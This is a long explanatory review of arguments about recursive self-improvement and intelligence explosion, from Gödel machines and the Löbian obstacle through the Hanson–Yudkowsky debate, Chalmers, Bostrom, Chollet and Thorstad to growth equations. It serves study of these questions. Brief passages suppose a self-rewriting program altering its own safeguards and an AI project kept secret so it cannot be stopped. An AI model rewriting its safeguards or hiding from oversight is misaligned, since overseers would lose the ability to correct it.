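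Applying the improver to itself is not enough for sustained self-improvement, either. Yampolskiy imagines a program that makes other programs run faster being run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The extra speed would not help it find new kinds of improvement. A seed AI would have to keep discovering new methods. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that did this, and nobody knew how intelligent a program would have to be to start.

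### How the Gödel machine works

Eurisko judged changes by their past record, which left it open to H59. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, designed a machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) specifies it roughly as follows.

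1. **The initial program.** It has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, deals with the outside world. A proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program.
2. **The description.** The program contains axioms, statements that it takes as true. They describe the hardware, the initial program itself, the costs and rewards of actions, and whatever the designers know about the environment. Others supply the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability.
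3. **The goal.** A further axiom defines the utility *u* that the machine has to maximise. In the standard case this is the total reward it can expect from the present moment *t* to the end of its life *T*, or *u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)].
4. **The search.** The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. It is looking for a proof that *u*(run the rewrite now) > *u*(carry on with the present program).
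5. **The rewrite.** When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, for much the same reason that von Neumann's machine could carry its own plan. Programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own source code. A Gödel machine only has to show that a rewrite is better than continuing unchanged, not calculate the rewrite's exact value. It might be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

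### The optimality theorem

In his main theorem, Schmidhuber proves that if the goal can be written as a formula and the axioms are consistent, making any rewrite the machine chooses in this way has higher expected utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find another one. He calls such a rewrite "globally optimal".

The proof is short. Keeping the present program means continuing the search, so the value of keeping it already accounts for every better rewrite the search might find later. If waiting for one of those were better, the inequality in step 4 would be false, and a machine that reasons correctly could not have proved it.

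The theorem is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. It compares a rewrite only with what the present searcher would go on to find, and it does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. The axioms must also be true, because a machine with consistent but false axioms about its hardware or the world could prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

The search can also take far too long. The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, giving longer ones a smaller share of the time. Schmidhuber shows that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest such program, but the constant can be enormous. If the programming language has 10 instructions and the right proof-writing program is 20 instructions long, the factor is about 10²⁰. A proof that this program could write in a thousand steps might take the searcher 10²³ steps, or about three million years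 at a billion steps a second.

### Why proof is so restrictive

Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore some real improvements because it cannot prove them, however long it searches. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in some specified way, such as solving a problem better than its predecessor. Schmidhuber replies that the machine never has to judge every possible program. It needs only some improvements that it can prove, and searching is the only way to find out whether any exist.

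He also argues that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is much less convincing, because AI researchers rarely prove that a change will help; they try it and measure the result. Whether a new network design will learn better from a vast collection of text depends on facts about that text that nobody has written down as axioms. Present-day self-modifying systems therefore test their changes instead of proving that they will help.

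Another difficulty arises when the machine considers a successor that will also rewrite itself based on its own proofs. To approve this successor, the machine seems to need to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the machine would have to establish this about its own proofs too. The logician Martin Löb showed that a system of this kind can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. If it could prove this for every X, it could prove everything, including falsehoods.

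The machine could safely approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. This is a logical form of the degeneration that worried von Neumann. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) attributes this "Löbian obstacle" to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) and describes reasoning with probabilities as a partial way round it. The obstacle applies to machines that require certainty. A laboratory can adopt a successor because it did well on tests, though the tests may have missed something.

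### The limits Yampolskiy collected

By 2015 researchers had proposed many other reasons why RSI might stall, and Yampolskiy's survey brought them together. Besides the limits of proof, it includes these:

| Proposed limit | Argument | How serious it is |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light, quantum noise and energy limit what any computer can do | Real, but Yampolskiy thought AI was probably very far from it |
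| Perfect solutions | Nobody can improve on perfect play at checkers | Applies only to tasks that have a best possible solution |
| Comparison | One version may be better at chess and another at poker, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence far above human level | Serious for any system that has to choose between versions |
| Procrastination | If a change would be just as good later, a machine might put it off for ever | Avoidable: Schmidhuber's alternative rule accepts any change provably no worse than waiting |
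| Self-understanding | A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and a system that gets cleverer may also get harder to understand | Unclear, since a system can improve one part of itself without understanding the whole |
| Errors | Harmless bugs may build up over generations until they damage the system or its judgement of successors | Serious, because tests tend to miss bugs that do no harm at first |

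The survey also reports a mathematical limit from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. If a program rewrites itself without outside input, anyone who has the first version can reproduce version *n* by running the process *n* times. The only extra information they need is *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. After a million generations, the program therefore contains only about 20 bits of information that were not in the original.

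But Mahoney's limit applies to information, which is different from ability. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess by playing only against itself. The limit also doesn't apply to a system that runs experiments or collects data, as AI laboratories do.

Yampolskiy sketches a proof that deliberate RSI is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But this argument counts anything a program could eventually become as something it can already do, which would mean that AlphaZero could beat a chess champion before it had played a single game.

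Yampolskiy did not think these arguments settled the question. He expected the debate to continue until someone found an insurmountable obstacle or built a working example.

### Does RSI require self-reference?

In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed that RSI has a threshold, like von Neumann's critical size. They think a system needs "introspection", which they define as the ability to recover a complete description of itself and simulate its own operation for a limited number of steps. The system can then use the simulation to decide what to change. Introspection in this sense has nothing to do with consciousness.

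Zhang and colleagues first show that such programs can exist. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that, for any procedure that turns one program into another and always finishes, some program behaves the same before and after the procedure is applied to it. Zhang and colleagues choose a procedure that simulates a program for *T* steps, evaluates the result and modifies the program accordingly. Kleene's theorem then guarantees a program that simulates, evaluates and modifies itself in this way. If it accepts only changes that it has proved worthwhile, it is equivalent to a Gödel machine.

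Next they argue that this structure is necessary. Suppose a system can work out and make any edit to any part of itself, and nobody supplies it with its own code. It must be able to write out its entire code, since even an edit that changes nothing requires that. Like von Neumann's machine, it can't hold a full copy of itself, so it must contain a compressed description and machinery for expanding it.

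A program that can rewrite every part of itself can also rewrite its safeguards, so only a barrier it cannot alter can protect them unconditionally. Lenat had a similar problem with H59.

The argument that introspection is necessary is sound for the systems it describes, but it doesn't establish that recursive self-improvement needs introspection. Being able to make every possible edit is a much stronger requirement than continuing to improve. A system might improve for a long time while some of its code stays fixed. People have become much better at science over the centuries without being able to simulate their own brains.

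Another problem is the theorem's assumption that nobody supplies the system with its code. An AI laboratory keeps its models and training code in files that an AI agent could read. If the "system" is the model alone, those files come from outside and the theorem doesn't apply. If the system is the whole laboratory, it already contains the files, which provide much of the required description without any model having to introspect. Either way, a series of models can build better successors by experimenting on them from the outside.

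Zhang and colleagues also point out that language models asked to revise their own answers often stop improving after a few rounds. They suggest that the models don't understand themselves well enough. But they cite evidence that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, so the models may instead lack a reliable way to tell whether a revision is better.

The strongest evidence against the proposal would be a series of AI systems that kept getting better at AI research without human help, even though none could simulate itself. Defenders could reply that such systems still depended on outside files and tests, but then the threshold would hold only by definition. A fairer test would give otherwise identical systems information of varying accuracy about their own workings, keep the outside feedback the same, and see which kept improving longer. If accuracy made no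 difference, introspection would probably not be the bottleneck. A system with full introspection that stopped improving would not refute the proposal, because Zhang and colleagues claim only that introspection is necessary.

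## Would the gains compound? The philosophical dispute (2008–2024)

A program that could rewrite every part of itself might still gain less from each rewrite than from the one before. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 on their shared blog, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. They used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else in the world.

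### One project or a whole economy

Hanson started with an imaginary company called UberTool. Toolmakers use tools, so the tools in a set can help improve one another. UberTool plans to improve one such set in private over many rounds, and to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

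Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help a team build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be different.

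Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop left out the users' brains, which did most of the thinking and which better software didn't change. In his account, natural selection built brains and brains built science, but neither changed itself much. An AI that improved the algorithms it thinks with would be the first optimiser without such a fixed layer. He compared the difference to that between spending a bond's interest and reinvesting it. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year yields $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest, and about $1,645 if the owner reinvests it.

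Yudkowsky expected a loop of this kind either to peter out or to go "foom", since a gentle rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more and grows if it leads to 1.0006. Hanson objected that dozens of factors in an economy speed each other up, yet the total usually still grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. If gentle growth required such a precise balance, he argued, economies should have lost it long ago. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had stayed the same throughout.

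Hanson tried to test this. If changes to the improver matter most, growth should have sped up most when they happened. But the arrival of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, and he doubted that writing caused farming or that scientific thinking alone caused industry. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was over-interpreting him and that it hadn't occurred to him to derive such predictions. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry about a future change to the improver if past ones hadn't caused the speed-ups. This is a fair question, and Yudkowsky's theory is hard to check without an answer. Still, no earlier change let a mind rewrite its own workings, so the historical record is weak evidence either way.

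Yudkowsky drew his evidence from human evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size, and natural selection didn't need ten times as long for each further step towards them. He inferred that the search for better brains had not run into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. As a reason to expect gains beyond that level, he pointed to the many visible flaws in human thinking that a designer could correct. Hanson answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell anyone how to build a car, and he was right that a visible flaw need not be easy to fix. The evolutionary evidence also comes from the one lineage that got this far, and its history may not be typical, since only a species whose brains had kept improving could discuss the question.

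Hanson accepted that machines could transform growth, and thought the next great innovation might have the world economy doubling about every month. But he doubted that one project could pull away from everyone else. Competitors copy each other, share standards and buy from the same suppliers, which shrinks the leader's advantage. In a 2010 post he imagined someone discovering a deep theory of cities and using it to design one that outcompeted all the others. Nobody fears this, he wrote, because cities work well by getting many details right, and he thought minds were similar. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

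In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson stated more exactly what would have to be true for a single project to win. Past software innovations have varied in how widely they apply, how much they cost and how large a team they take. If the software behind the first human-level AI follows the same pattern, many teams will build it and none will be far ahead. A runaway project would need innovations that were much more general and much larger than past ones. Yudkowsky expected such innovations because he thought intelligence consisted mostly of architecture, and architecture mostly of deep insights.

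Yudkowsky was less committed to a particular speed. When Hanson summarised his scenario as about twenty orders of magnitude of growth in a week, Yudkowsky corrected him, saying it would take some years to reach a critical point, followed by two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI had advanced nanotechnology. A foom that took two years would support his argument just as well. Hanson remarked that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret that long.

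Their dispute was therefore mostly about who would own the loop and how fast it would run, and a version of it continued for more than a decade. In *3rd discussion*, notes of a later conversation with Yudkowsky, a critic named Richard complains that Yudkowsky's case relies on one powerful abstraction and neglects how messy such abstractions become when applied to the real world. Richard says this led Yudkowsky to wrongly predict dramatic jumps with little time in between to learn and prepare.

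### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument so that opponents would have to say which step they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

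1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as war or a decision not to continue, stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

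For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how easily the method that produces the first AI can be extended to produce a more intelligent one. Some methods are hard to extend. For example, getting better at biological reproduction doesn't produce more intelligent children, and simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. But programs and learning algorithms can usually be improved, so an AI produced by machine learning should soon have a better successor. Developers did use machine learning, which strengthens the second premise.

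Chalmers uses Good's reasoning in his third premise. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between it and its creator. AI₁ creates AI₂, which is more intelligent by at least δ. AI₂ then creates AI₃, and so on until some member of the series is AI++. His argument that the series continues depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

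If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to reach it. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which Chalmers gives as one way for the thesis to fail, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. He also notes that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

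His evidence for the thesis is thin. He expects a 10% gain in ability to bring breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and points out that the modest difference between Turing and an average person separated designing a computer from designing nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to this example on two grounds. It comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make, and one point on a curve can't show that the curve stays steep. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's computers could design anything at all. Both criticisms are correct, but they leave the thesis unsupported rather than show that it is false.

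Chalmers anticipated the worry about the word "intelligence". His argument also works for any ability G that is self-amplifying, meaning a system with more of G can create systems with proportionately more of it. If some other ability H tends to rise with G, H will explode too. G might be programming ability, and H some kind of reasoning. This version is more useful today because anyone can ask whether a particular skill amplifies itself. Programming would not amplify itself if a model that programs better still depends on someone else's research judgement to find out what is worth programming.

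He sorts the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles arise if no ability amplifies itself enough. Correlation obstacles arise if one does, but other abilities don't improve along with it. Defeaters are anything that prevents systems from using the abilities they have to build more capable successors.

| Obstacle | Chalmers's answer | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence is close to the maximum | It would be surprising if evolution had just reached the limit | How far the loop goes |
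| People can't create anything more intelligent than themselves | They can probably simulate brains and then improve on them | Whether the loop exists |
| Each gain is smaller than the last | Breakthroughs may enlarge the gains, and faster machines would make up for some of the loss | How far it goes, and how fast |
| The ability that explodes is not linked to others | A better designer could still build systems that have the others | Which abilities it reaches |
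| A disaster or a shortage of resources | Energy should last for many generations of AI+, but he can't rule out a disaster | How far it goes |
| People or machines don't want successors, or prevent them | This is the likeliest obstacle, though far from certain | Whether it starts or continues |

In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the paper. He said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he considered perhaps the most promising place to attack.

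### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, dropped the assumption that the problem stays equally hard. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he wrote:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom calls the point at which the system begins to supply most of it the "crossover". According to a summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 6*, he thought money and interest would increase sharply around the human level, and that after the crossover the effort would grow with the system's intelligence. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall, and concluded that a takeoff taking anywhere from minutes to a few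 years was more likely than a slower one.

The ratio usefully separates more effort from an easier problem as reasons why progress might accelerate. It also shows that the crossover is not the self-sustaining threshold, because recalcitrance could rise faster than the system's own effort.

But the ratio can't predict anything by itself. Recalcitrance is effort divided by the gain it produced, so the equation holds whatever happens. If progress stalls, recalcitrance turns out to have been high. A forecast needs separate evidence about how recalcitrance changes as the system improves. Thorstad examined Bostrom's reasons for expecting it to be low.

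Three of them are ordinary ways to improve a system: simplifying a simulated brain once one exists, giving an AI more to read, and running it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all three are plausible but denies that together they would produce an explosion. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, for example, and the knowledge in it has helped only to a limited extent. The other two are that a single missing insight might produce superintelligence in one leap, or that an AI's general reasoning might become good enough to improve its own design. Thorstad calls these restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion also found the case for low recalcitrance weak, since unused hardware and unread text are one-off gains that developers had probably used up already. If so, Bostrom's argument has to rest on a huge increase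 in effort.

Bostrom also drew on the history of computing. If roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each doubling takes about the same effort as the last but adds twice as many units of capacity, so the effort per unit halves each time. If the system also supplies the effort, every doubling of its intelligence makes it improve four times as fast. In Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

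Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because keeping up the pace of chip improvement took about eighteen times as much research by 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom can still say that recalcitrance fell steeply, if progress is measured in transistors. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, and the last added roughly a million times as many transistors as the first, for about eighteen times the effort. Thorstad's more important reply is that a chip with a million times the transistors does not make a computer a million times as intelligent. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the unit of measurement. Chalmers had warned of a similar problem with his own argument, which could fail on a different scale of intelligence, such as a logarithmic one.

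### Chollet: intelligence outside the head

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, rejected the idea of intelligence as a quantity inside a machine. In a 2017 essay, whose summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argued that intelligence is "situational", meaning that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He wrote that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve much more and would be unable to design a far better one.

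Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky called this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. The comparison counters the claim that brains hardly matter, because moving a chimpanzee to a university would not make it a scientist. It is less effective against the claim about bottlenecks, because once brains are good enough to use a civilisation's resources, better laboratories and more colleagues may do more for discovery than cleverer individuals would.

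In a similar spirit, *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) separates intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the general ability to solve problems with aids such as tools. Human intelligence has hardly changed in historical times, yet people can do vastly more than their ancestors could. This counts against a lone program reaching superintelligence just by thinking, but in favour of a loop that runs through a whole laboratory, where AI systems can use tools and data from earlier ones. Chollet's point about surroundings therefore concerns whether the loop can exist inside a single mind.

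He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solver beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. This annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who replied that the theorem establishes only the trivial point that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances of a problem. The theorem fails as an objection because, as a contributor to a forum discussion, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, added, the physical universe is not random, and a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform humans in this one.

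Chollet's best evidence was the history of science. Mind Matters (2018) reports his view that intelligence will keep increasing at a linear pace, as other scientific achievements have. Scientific discoveries already produce better instruments, which lead to more discoveries, and the number of scientists and their budgets have grown enormously. Chollet argued that if all this brought only steady progress, AI research should also progress steadily.

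There is no agreed unit of scientific progress, so "linear" is partly a judgement about how important past discoveries were. But suppose progress has been linear, and each step takes twice the research effort of the one before. People kept up a steady pace by doubling the effort each time. An AI loop could do the same without outside help if each step also doubled the research that AI systems could do, perhaps by making them half as expensive to run. The loop would slow down if each step added less than that, and speed up if it added more. So the history of science doesn't rule out compounding, though it suggests that each step would have to increase AI research capacity a great deal.

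### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the claim that growth in their intelligence would keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

His first reason is that the claim is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence. At 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, so many proponents assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Fast growth also tends to end. A well-known 1960 paper projected that world population would become infinite in 2026. It is now 2026, and demographers expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good warning against assuming that any trend will continue indefinitely. But gains can compound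 without growing hyperbolically. Doubling every two years produces a thousandfold increase in twenty years. Such sustained growth is unusual, but by Thorstad's own figures the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in fifty years.

The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs; by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that replacing the researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the remaining ideas would still be harder to find.

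Yudkowsky had described in 2008 how a researcher might, for a while, keep ideas from getting harder to find. Some insights, such as calculus, reveal the structure of a whole class of problems and make all of them easier to solve. A simpler answer is that in an AI loop, discoveries add to the capacity for further research. Whether they add enough to offset the growing difficulty is the same question that Chollet's history of science left open, and Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already account for this difficulty. The argument that ideas get harder to find bears on whether the loop can sustain itself and how far it gets, but it can't settle either question without numbers.

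Thorstad's third reason is that bottlenecks limit the whole process, as Amdahl's law describes. Chip factories, mines and power stations could all be bottlenecks. This is the right objection to what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. In his example, each machine takes two years of its own time to produce a successor 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The first generation takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so an infinite number of generations fit into four years.

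If making chips adds half a year to each generation, and faster thinking can't shorten that time, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain take over 28 years instead of four. The final machines are just as intelligent, because a fixed delay slows the loop without changing the size of each gain. A bottleneck would do more harm if it also shrank the gains, for instance if better ideas were useless without larger experiments that nobody could pay for.

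The fourth reason is physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, putting more of them on a chip produces more heat, and new factories cost billions. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both accept that physics sets a ceiling, but they doubt that human brains are anywhere near it. Yudkowsky noted that neurons fire about a hundred times a second at best, while processors run through billions of cycles a second. If the ceiling is high enough, machines could far surpass people before they reach it and stop improving.

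Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear improvement. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power. He invites anyone who objects to these measures to propose better ones.

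Whether a chess program's progress looks linear or exponential depends on the measure. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one anywhere on the scale. A program that gains 400 points twice has made linear progress in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent have risen a hundredfold. Neither number is the true measure of its intelligence, and we can't infer from either whether it could help write a better chess program.

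How hard it is to make progress also depends on the method. During the 2008 debate Michael Vassar, a commenter, observed that people seem to raise their chess rank steadily with more study, while a search program needs exponentially more computing power for the same gain. Yudkowsky explained that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue searched through raw positions, whereas the champion Garry Kasparov searched through patterns. Poor returns to computing power may therefore be a feature of particular algorithms, which an AI researcher would be trying to improve. Thorstad's evidence is strong against the idea that faster chips alone would produce an explosion, but weaker against RSI, where the gains could come from better methods.

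### What events have overtaken

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the loop need not begin at the human level, but he thought it far from obvious that a less intelligent system could drive it. Language models now write most of Anthropic's code while people still set the research goals, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" even for loops in which humans do almost all the work. Developers can therefore start measuring the gains from each generation of models without waiting for the single ultraintelligent machine with which the earlier arguments began.

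## Equations for the feedback loop (1985–2026)

To predict where the loop is heading from measurements of successive models, researchers need a theory of how the gains add up. AI researchers began writing such theories long before there was anything to measure. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) considered what would happen once ten thousand machines, each about as capable as a human computer scientist, cost 100 million dollars. He expected hardware prices to fall that far by about 2025. The machines would roughly match the human community of computer scientists, and they would work on making computers even cheaper.

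At the time, the price of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of researchers, so that a community twice as large would halve the price in two years. In slightly altered notation, his model has two equations:

d*s*/d*t* = *R* · *p*

d(ln *p*)/d*t* = 0.173 · *s*

The expression d/d*t* means the rate of change per year. The size of the research community, people and machines together, is *s*, and the computing power that a dollar buys is *p*. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending on new machines, as a fraction of the 100 million dollars that would buy a whole artificial community at the starting price. According to the first equation, a given budget adds more researchers when computing is cheap. According to the second, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers, and the number 0.173 makes *p* double every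 four years while *s* is 1. Together they give

d*s*/d*t* = 0.087 · (*s*² − 1) + *R*

Because of the *s*² term, doubling a large community roughly quadruples the rate at which it grows. With any positive spending, *s* reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about four and a half years if *R* is 1, eleven years if *R* is 0.1, and twenty-one and a half if *R* is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. At *R* = 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double and is about 12 times its original size after ten years. It passes 100 times its original size about six weeks before *s* becomes infinite.

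Solomonoff called this date the "infinity point" but didn't expect anything infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the critical assumption was that prices would keep falling, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies. He still considered a hundredfold increase within the eleven years very likely, and compared the result to a century of inventions, from the car to the laser, arriving in a single year.

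The model's main weakness is its assumption that research never gets harder. In the model, a community of constant size halves the price of computing every four years forever, but Thorstad pointed out that real chipmakers have needed more and more research to keep up the pace.

### The standard model

Most recent models allow for this difficulty. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

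d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*)

| Symbol | Meaning in models of AI research |
|---|---|
| *A* | Algorithmic efficiency: how much AI a given amount of compute yields |
| *L* | Research labour |
| *δ* (delta) | How productive each researcher is at the start |
| *λ* (lambda) | How strongly extra labour raises the rate of progress; below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work |
| *β* (beta) | How quickly ideas become harder to find as *A* rises |
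| *C* | Compute available for running AI researchers |

Cunningham and colleagues note that the training compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, *A* rose 700-fold.

If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice the progress. If *β* is 0.5, the same researchers achieve only half their initial percentage growth once *A* has quadrupled. A fixed number of people therefore can't keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate. Jones attributed technology's steady growth in the past to population growth.

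AI could replace population growth in this account. Suppose AI systems do all the research. More compute runs more of them, and better algorithms run more of them on the same compute, so

*L* = *C* · *A*

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · (*C* · *A*)^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*) = *δ* · *C*^*λ* · *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

If compute stays fixed, *δ* · *C*^*λ* is just a constant, *k*, and the equation becomes

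d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*n*, where *n* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Each doubling of *A* now has two opposite effects on the percentage growth rate. It doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*, and it makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^*β*. If *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.6, the growth rate rises by about 15% with every doubling. If the two values are swapped, it falls by about 13%.

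The letter *r* causes confusion in this literature. Many writers use it for the research returns, *λ*/*β*, while Ord uses it for the growth exponent, called *n* here. Both pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but they can differ widely elsewhere. For example, *λ* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.1 give research returns of 2 but a growth exponent of only 1.1.

While efficiency and research effort are both growing steadily, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so economists can try to estimate it from past data without knowing *λ* and *β* separately. Permanently doubling research labour eventually raises efficiency by *r* doublings, and in the AI loop each of those doublings doubles the labour again. *r* therefore plays much the same role as *g* in the simple arithmetic of rounds and gains. The exponent *n* is more useful for working out how growth will change over time.

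The assumption that *L* = *C* · *A* describes a later stage than the one AI companies had reached by 2026, since it leaves no room for people who set goals and judge results. Cunningham and colleagues avoid it by working with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration adds up two routes by which today's algorithms affect tomorrow's progress:

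(effect of existing algorithms on the difficulty of finding new ones) + (effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

In the standard model, the first term is 1 − *β* and the second is *λ*, so their sum is *n*. The general version also covers laboratories where people do part of the work. Suppose the first term is 0.6, a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.6%. The second term is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the sum is 0.9, just below the threshold. Because the second term is a product, models that are very good at research contribute little to the loop if better algorithms hardly improve the next model.

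### A worked example

The equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*n* is the standard model with *k* = 1. Let *A* start at 1 and measure time in years.

| Year | *n* = 0.9 | *n* = 1 | *n* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

At *n* = 1, *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. At *n* = 0.9, *A* equals (1 + 0.1*t*)^10, and the growth rate falls to half its initial value by year 10. At *n* = 1.1, *A* equals 1/(1 − 0.1*t*)^10. The growth rate doubles by year 5 and reaches ten times its initial value by year 9, and at year 10 the formula divides by zero.

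After one year the three cases are still hard to tell apart. The timing also depends heavily on how far *n* is above the threshold. In this example *A* becomes infinite after 1/(*n* − 1) years, which is five years for *n* = 1.2 and a hundred for *n* = 1.01. With *n* = 1.01, *A* is 169 after five years, not much higher than the 148 of ordinary exponential growth.

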